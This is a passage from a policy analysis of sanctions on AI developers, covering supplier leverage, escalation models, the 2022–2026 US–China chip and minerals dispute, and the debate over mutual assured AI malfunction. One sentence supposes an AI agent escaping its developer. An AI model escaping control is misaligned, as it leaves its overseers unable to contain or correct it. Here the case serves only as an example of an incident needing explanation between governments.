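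**Employees** are hard to replace and know more about possible breaches than any outsider. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories, who included Amodei and other senior executives, did not threaten to stop work.

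After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees said they might leave, and the board reinstated him within days. This threat was a very effective sanction, but it targeted the body responsible for overseeing the company. Many employees also owned shares whose value depended on OpenAI's success, which is a conflict of interest in any dispute over slowing down.

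Recruits can apply gentler pressure. Amodei writes that when people choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's appeal, but the mechanism is plausible and requires little of anyone involved. It works best for practices that recruits can see, and less well for something like a secret training run.

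### Who would go first

Each of these suppliers has a reason to wait for another to act. Suppose a cloud company earns $1 billion a year from a reckless developer, and cutting the developer off would reduce the expected damage to everyone by $4 billion. If the company would bear an eighth of that damage, it would save $500 million by acting but lose $1 billion. It does better to keep supplying the developer and hope someone else acts, which makes it a second-order free rider.

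Substitutes make this worse, because if a competing cloud company takes over the contract, the developer carries on and the first company has lost $1 billion for nothing. Anthropic continued to supply Claude to Cursor after OpenAI left, which shows how readily this can happen, whatever the merits of OpenAI's decision. Suppliers could avoid the problem by acting together, as in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model of collective punishment, but competition law makes such an agreement risky.

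The supplier most likely to act first is therefore one that would lose little. A chip maker with a long queue of buyers could sell a reckless developer's allocation to someone else at nearly the same price. Shortages also increase the chip maker's leverage, because the developer would struggle to find other chips. An engineer with several job offers can leave and lose little, though a single resignation rarely changes a company's plans. A rival developer may even gain by acting, so it is the most willing to punish, and its accusations deserve the most scrutiny.

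Public appeals have not solved this problem. Felstead says the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. Suppliers could do better if each wrote a safety condition into its contracts before anyone had broken it and had an outside auditor decide when it applies. Even then, a supplier could ignore the clause if its largest customer broke it.

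A law could remove that choice by requiring every cloud company to suspend a developer that had crossed a defined limit. No cloud company would then lose the customer to a competitor by complying. Felstead similarly argues that developers that stop because a statute requires them to are not conspiring, but he sees no sign that Congress is about to pass such a statute.

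## Whether sanctions on a developer would escalate

Even if a law required every cloud company to cut off a reckless developer, the developer or its government could still hit back. How far the exchange goes depends on how often each side replies and how harshly. Suppose every sanction draws a reply with probability $\rho$, and each reply does $k$ times as much damage as the act it answers. A first sanction that does damage $s$ then leads to an expected total of

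$$s\left(1+\rho k+(\rho k)^2+\dots\right)=\frac{s}{1-\rho k},$$

as long as $\rho k$ is below 1. In Nikiforakis's stable groups, targets retaliated 30% of the time. If their replies were 20% harsher on average, the total would be about 1.6 times the first punishment, and the exchange would soon die out. (Teo's language models barely retaliated, but they saw no record of having been punished.) Governments probably reply more often than students do. If the target always replies, and each reply is 10% harsher than the last, $\rho k$ is 1.1 and the damage grows until one side decides to stop.

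### Routes to escalation

The simplest response for a sanctioned developer is to retaliate in kind. A developer that loses access to a rival's model can withdraw access to its own. Retaliation in kind works only if each side depends on the other for the same thing, which is hardly true of the US and China in advanced chips.

A target that cannot respond in kind can still retaliate if the punisher needs something else from it. Governments have more options for retaliating than companies, because they can answer a measure against one industry with a measure against another.

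The target can also hurry to finish before the sanction takes effect. In Han and colleagues' short race, an unsafe team wins after about 67 rounds, so a sanction that starts in round 70 would come too late, and announcing it in round 50 would give the team a reason to speed up. Rushing makes sense only if the target is near its goal, has enough chips in stock and expects that reaching the goal will free it from the sanction. Iran's nuclear programme is a partial example. After the US left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, Iran began enriching uranium beyond the agreement's limits in 2019. It had lost most of what it gained by complying, though it was not racing a deadline.

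A government will launch a pre-emptive strike only if it believes that waiting will leave it weaker, that an attack would work and that it could bear the response. In July 1941 the US froze Japan's assets, which cut off about four-fifths of its oil imports. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, before its fuel ran too low to fight a war. A country that loses access to new chips doesn't face that kind of deadline, because its installed chips keep running, though it may fear falling too far behind.

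Finally, a target may mistake a sanction for an attack. This is likely when the punisher also gains commercially or militarily, when the target can do nothing to end the sanction, and when neither side has a trusted way to ask what the other intends. US chip controls meet the first two conditions, because they help the US keep its lead in AI and apply to Chinese developers no matter how careful they are about safety.

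### The chip dispute from 2022 to 2026

China has responded to US chip controls mainly by restricting mineral exports. Gallium and germanium are used in specialized chips, fibre optics and infrared equipment, and China produces nearly all the world's primary gallium. Rare earths are metals used in products such as strong magnets. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

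| Date | Step | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | The US restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | No comparable Chinese measure |
| July 3, 2023 | China announces licences for gallium and germanium, from August 1 | The Netherlands had announced limits on chipmaking machines on June 30 |
| October 17, 2023 | The US tightens its chip thresholds | Nvidia had designed chips to stay within the old ones |
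| October 20, 2023 | China announces licences for more kinds of graphite | The US step three days earlier |
| December 2, 2024 | The US adds 140 organizations to its Entity List and restricts high-bandwidth memory | Chinese progress in making advanced chips |
| December 3, 2024 | China bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | The US step a day earlier |
| April 4, 2025 | China requires licences for seven rare earths | President Trump had announced large tariffs on April 2 |
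| September 29, 2025 | The US extends Entity List restrictions to majority-owned affiliates | Listed companies had been buying through subsidiaries |
| October 9, 2025 | China announces controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods containing Chinese ones | The US step ten days earlier |
| October 10, 2025 | Trump threatens an extra 100% tariff and controls on software | The Chinese step a day earlier |
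| October 30, 2025 | Trump and Xi Jinping agree on a truce in Busan, South Korea | Three weeks of threats and talks |

Most of the Chinese measures appear to be responses to chip controls, though timing alone can't prove it. Officials could hardly have written the graphite rules in three days, so they probably had them ready and chose when to release them. The April controls on seven rare earths, the best-known Chinese countermeasure, are an exception because they were a response to tariffs. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the October 2025 measures as a dramatic widening of those April controls.

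Most of the American steps had causes other than Chinese retaliation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that traced the 2022 controls to a small group of officials. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Nvidia had found ways around those controls, so the US would presumably have tightened them in 2023 even if China had never restricted gallium exports. When one side retaliates and the other carries on with its own plan, the exchange can still do a lot of damage, but it lacks the feedback that makes $\rho k$ exceed 1.

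In October 2025, by contrast, China responded to the affiliates rule and Trump responded to China, all within eleven days. Misunderstanding may have contributed. American officials presented the rule as closing a loophole, whereas China's commerce ministry counted it among a series of hostile measures since the two sides had met in Madrid in September. Global Rift points out that China's claim of control over foreign products containing its rare earths copied a power the US had long used over chips. China thus retaliated with the same kind of legal power but applied it to a different material.

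Both sides retreated when Trump and Xi met, before the extra tariff and most of the October controls had taken effect. China suspended the October measures for a year, and the US suspended the affiliates rule for the same period. China soon suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony as well. But the truce didn't settle the dispute. The earlier US chip controls stayed, as did China's licensing of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric vehicles and missiles.

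The two governments have since extended the truce for short periods at a time. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension to January 10, 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The two governments also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). On November 9, China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls to the same date.

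The US chip rule on foreign data centres took effect on November 19. Five days later, China extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US. The suspension was due to end on November 27 and now runs until January 27, 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) interprets the extension as an effort to avoid escalation after a summit the week before. In 2023 and 2024, by contrast, China followed new chip controls with new restrictions within days. China may still respond later, and the extension makes that easy because it lasts only two months.

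Of the five routes, retaliation elsewhere has the clearest support in this record, and misreading is plausible. China had few chips to withhold, so it could do little to retaliate in kind, though in May 2023 it barred the American memory maker Micron from supplying its critical infrastructure. Chinese companies stockpiled Nvidia chips before controls tightened, but this fell far short of a race to build superhuman AI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, is becoming a higher priority for China but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. Nobody has attacked a chip plant or data centre over the controls.

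Counter-punishment also worked in the October 2025 exchange, when China's threat got the US to suspend a sanction. A coalition enforcing a safety rule against either country would have to expect the same pressure. However, a safety sanction need not be as prone to escalation as the chip dispute, because the coalition could say which safety practice would end the sanction. The US has never named one that would make it lift the chip controls.

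### What research on economic sanctions finds

The usual starting point is a study by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, which found that sanctions worked in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about a third. The political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of the 40, which would cut the success rate to about 4%. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, he argued that, of the other 35, force had settled 18, the target had never made the demanded concession in eight, six were trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge.

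The two sides disagree about what counts as a successful sanction. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the punishing country achieved its aim, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success, so a partial concession that sanctions helped to bring about ($3\times3$) qualifies. Pape counts a success only if the target gave up a significant part of what the punisher demanded and no other explanation, such as military force, is more credible. In the exchange that includes Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, Elliott defended counting cases where sanctions only contributed to the outcome, because governments usually combine sanctions with other pressure.

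Both definitions are reasonable, but they serve different purposes. Pape's is useful for judging whether sanctions can replace force, which is what matters to anyone hoping to enforce an AI limit without violence. The broader definition suits a government that already plans to use diplomacy and technical help as well. It can be hard to judge whether sanctions count as a success. In 1990 some economists expected them to drive Iraq out of Kuwait within a year, but a US-led coalition went to war after about five months, so nobody knows whether the economists were right.

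If Pape is right, force settled 18 (45%) of the disputes that the original study had credited to sanctions. This counts against treating sanctions as a safe substitute for force. It does not mean the sanctions caused the fighting, because a dispute serious enough for war is also likely to attract sanctions first.

CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) reports an academic consensus that sanctions produce some meaningful change in behaviour about 40% of the time. In the 2007 study, sanctions succeeded in about half the cases where the aim was a modest policy change and in about 30% where it was a major one. Letting inspectors test a model might count as a modest change for a country, but ceasing to build more capable models certainly would not.

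Harsher sanctions don't reliably bring compliance either. In Cato Unbound, the original study's researchers pointed to Russia, which had kept Crimea even though its economy had suffered badly, and concluded that "substantial economic pain does not reliably deliver political acquiescence". *When Do Imposed Economic Sanctions Work?* faults the literature for judging effectiveness from the punishing country's point of view.

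Studies of imposed sanctions also miss many successes, because a target that is going to give in does best to give in when threatened. Suppose a government threatens 100 targets. Fifty comply at once, and ten of the rest comply after the sanctions begin. The threat has worked in 60% of cases, but counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 20%. A penalty for breaking an AI limit could likewise work without anyone imposing it, if the target believed the threat.

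A target that expects more conflict with the punisher is harder to move. Let $s$ be what the sanction takes from it, $v$ what it would give up by complying, and $f$ what compliance would lose it in a future dispute that it expects with probability $\pi$. It complies if

$$s > v + \pi f.$$

If $s$ is 15 and $v$ is 10, a friendly country gives in. A rival may see an even chance that conceding now would lose it another 20 points in a later dispute. It then expects to lose 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points by conceding, which is more than the 15 it would lose from the sanction, so it refuses. Concessions on AI could weaken a country for years, so $f$ may be large for China or the US. This is a strong reason to expect sanctions between them to fail. For the same reason, a sanction is more likely to work if compliance leaves the balance between the two countries unchanged, for example because both accept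 the same limit.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Sabotage is the most severe sanction that anyone has proposed in detail for a developer in another country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will not let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a rival could dominate everyone else, or lose control of its system and endanger them all. States would therefore disable a threatening project before it succeeded. The paper calls the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

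A state escalates in steps, starting with espionage and then secretly interfering with training runs or equipment. If that fails, it can launch open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this form of deterrence can be stable, because a government that expects sabotage has little reason to try for dominance. They want states to strengthen it by discussing these steps in advance, building data centres away from cities and opening them to inspection.

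*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a standoff like this may arise by default, and that it is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. Critics doubt that either side could do these things.

#### Red lines

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI differs from nuclear deterrence because a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so a country could approach superintelligence in steps that each seemed too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is very late to react, and that no clear line separates helping researchers from replacing them. Developers also cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able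 to do, and may make it more capable after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have said a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. No one knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also think talks could clarify what would trigger a response.

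The power-grid example is of limited help because a nationwide blackout is obvious, even if the threshold below it is vague, whereas the two sides could disagree about whether research had been automated at all. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and a foreign intelligence service would be attempting the same assessment from outside.

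#### Visibility

Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that spies would probably watch chips, data centres and computing power but miss new algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it had needed relatively little computing power. The US might also make the opposite mistake and conclude that China was close to superintelligence when it was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Espionage adds to the tension, since information that reveals a rival's progress may also help the spying country catch up.

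When dangerous projects are rare, false alarms are a serious problem even for a good intelligence service. Suppose 2% of the projects it assesses are dangerous, and it recognizes 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 18 dangerous ones and 98 harmless ones, so about 84% of its alarms would be false. A cautious government would look for more evidence before acting, but it would have less time to find it if the project were moving fast.

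Inspections would reduce these errors. But MIRI notes that the plan to get inspections by threatening sabotage is circular, because a state would need to see the project first to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal, and that states are at least likely to accept verification once they feel threatened. They are right that opposing MAIM doesn't remove the danger. Still, a false alarm does more harm if both governments have prepared to act on it.

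#### Dispersed computing and the limits of sabotage

An attack that only delays a project may not deter its developer. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild data centres, spread training over several sites or move it underground. MIRI adds that developers watch training closely and can restore a saved copy of the model after interference. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the US and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

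In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja quote a further objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization. A country that stops voluntarily loses its programme, which is about what it would lose to a successful attack, so it may as well carry on. Let $V$ be the value of succeeding, $K$ the investment still needed and $q$ the probability that sabotage stops the project for good. If stopping voluntarily is worth nothing, racing pays when

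$$(1-q)V > K.$$

With $V=100$ and $K=10$, sabotage deters only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. If attackers also inflict a loss of 50 whenever the sabotage succeeds, the required probability falls to 60%. This is why MIRI thinks the threat would have to extend to broader attacks, which are also the most likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be more effective than this. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and most developers have poor security. Protecting the data centres would take time and money away from the race. Even a rival that carried on would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate while it fortified its data centres, so others could prepare.

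Events in March 2026 support the point that data centres are physically vulnerable. Iranian drones or missiles forced three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain offline, in what observers believe were the first deliberate air strikes on data centres during a conflict. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an expert who said that hitting the exposed cooling equipment can be enough to take a data centre offline. But Iran was already at war, and an attacker would have to disable far more than three commercial sites to halt AI development in the US or China. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

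#### Who would strike first

Nuclear deterrence rests on the expectation that a country could absorb an attack and still devastate the attacker, so neither side gains by going first. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this by basing the system on the first strike. Each government would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough. He and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The AI Frontiers essay describes how this could spiral if each side expects to be attacked as it nears a breakthrough and so has a reason to attack earlier.

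The victim could also retaliate. In 2018 the US announced that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might reasonably prefer to accept an American lead. Wildeford and Delaney therefore think that threats of sabotage may lack credibility. This conflicts with the fear of a hair trigger, because a threat that nobody dares to carry out is unlikely to lead to a deliberate war. It could still lead to an accidental one if one government meant the threat and the other took it as a bluff.

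Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race without agreed rules would be more volatile, and that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose war if it had no lesser way to stop a rival. They also reject the test of surviving a first strike, because their scheme uses sabotage to prevent a project rather than to retaliate for an attack. This distinguishes their scheme from nuclear deterrence but doesn't remove the advantage of acting early. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that deterrence and an open race each raise the risk of escalation, and that deterrence would probably be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving.

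Whether sanctions would escalate depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines when such a race might tempt a state into war. The newsletter Import AI summarizes RAND's work on the question as saying that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Mazarr finds little sign that Chinese experts currently expect a sudden and decisive American advantage. Persuading the American and Chinese governments that superintelligence means total domination might make them negotiate, but it would also strengthen the motive for an attack.

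Descriptions of a proposed intervention can also escalate. The summary of *Superpowers and AGI* recommends an exercise to test when and how the US might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. An AI-generated entry on an OECD monitoring site, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), described the report as suggesting military strikes. A foreign official who saw only the OECD entry would have a much more alarming picture of American thinking.

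### What could keep a dispute contained

The US and China depend on each other's trade, so both could lose from escalation. The October 2025 threats would have harmed American manufacturers and Chinese exporters, which probably helped to produce a truce within three weeks. But this dependence also made the threats possible, and both countries now have a reason to reduce it. Once the US can get enough rare earths elsewhere and China can make enough chips, each will be less able to harm the other by withholding supplies, but will also have less reason to avoid escalation.

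Small, reversible steps help if a target that changes its behaviour can recover what it lost, as with the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in lasting commons. A month's suspension of chip deliveries is easy to reverse, but a destroyed data centre takes years to replace. For a dangerous training run that could finish within the month, a temporary halt under inspection would work better than a warning, because it stops the run without destroying anything.

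Agreed procedures can also cap retaliation. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a country that wins a case may impose countermeasures only up to the harm it suffered, and arbitrators decide the amount. In the dispute over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, arbitrators allowed the US to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and the EU to impose them on about $4 billion of American goods. The two sides suspended those tariffs in 2021. In the terms used above, the rule holds $k$ at or below 1. However, trade losses are much easier to estimate than the danger from an AI system, and the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019.

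China and the US have no such procedure for AI. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* reports that in September 2026 Bessent discussed a formal AI dialogue with Chinese leaders, including a channel for communicating about serious incidents. This channel could prevent some misunderstandings, for instance by letting one government explain that an escaped agent was an accident and not a cyberattack. It would not settle a disagreement about a breach.

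A third-party inspector trusted by both governments could reduce the risk of escalation by confirming that a developer had crossed a limit before anyone imposed a sanction, and that it had stopped before they lifted it. But an inspector able to detect a forbidden training run may also learn valuable secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections, which might reveal only whether a data centre had complied. Both governments would then have to trust the inspection software.

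Some protections against attack would make verification harder. Mazarr recommends dispersing, concealing and hardening AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain from striking it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make it more resilient. But MIRI's draft treaty depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are, and Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification as a sign of hostile intent. Backup power, stronger cyber defences and air defence could make declared sites safer without hiding them.

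### A company under its own government's law

When a government fines a developer on its own territory, most of these forms of escalation are unavailable to the developer. It cannot use military force against the regulator or cut off its mineral supply, but it can go to court, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's designation. In that case the government escalated, and judicial review limited part of the escalation.

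Companies can still retaliate through politics. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a group of political action committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. The group had more than $100 million in commitments. Such spending is legal, and its backers would call it ordinary political participation, but legislators who see it may become less willing to impose penalties, just as players in Nikiforakis's experiment were less willing to punish others who could punish them in return.

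Developers would also have a strong incentive to finish their largest training runs before an announced domestic capability limit took effect. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by applying the limit to the use of existing models as well as to new training, or by requiring developers to register large runs from the day the law is proposed. A state can enforce these rules at home with inspectors and court orders, so it does not need to threaten sabotage.

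The distinction is less clear when the developer is foreign. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act could draw the same reaction, even if the Commission followed its procedures and would have fined a European company just as much. The developer could contest the fine both by appealing to the EU's Court of Justice and by asking its own government for help.
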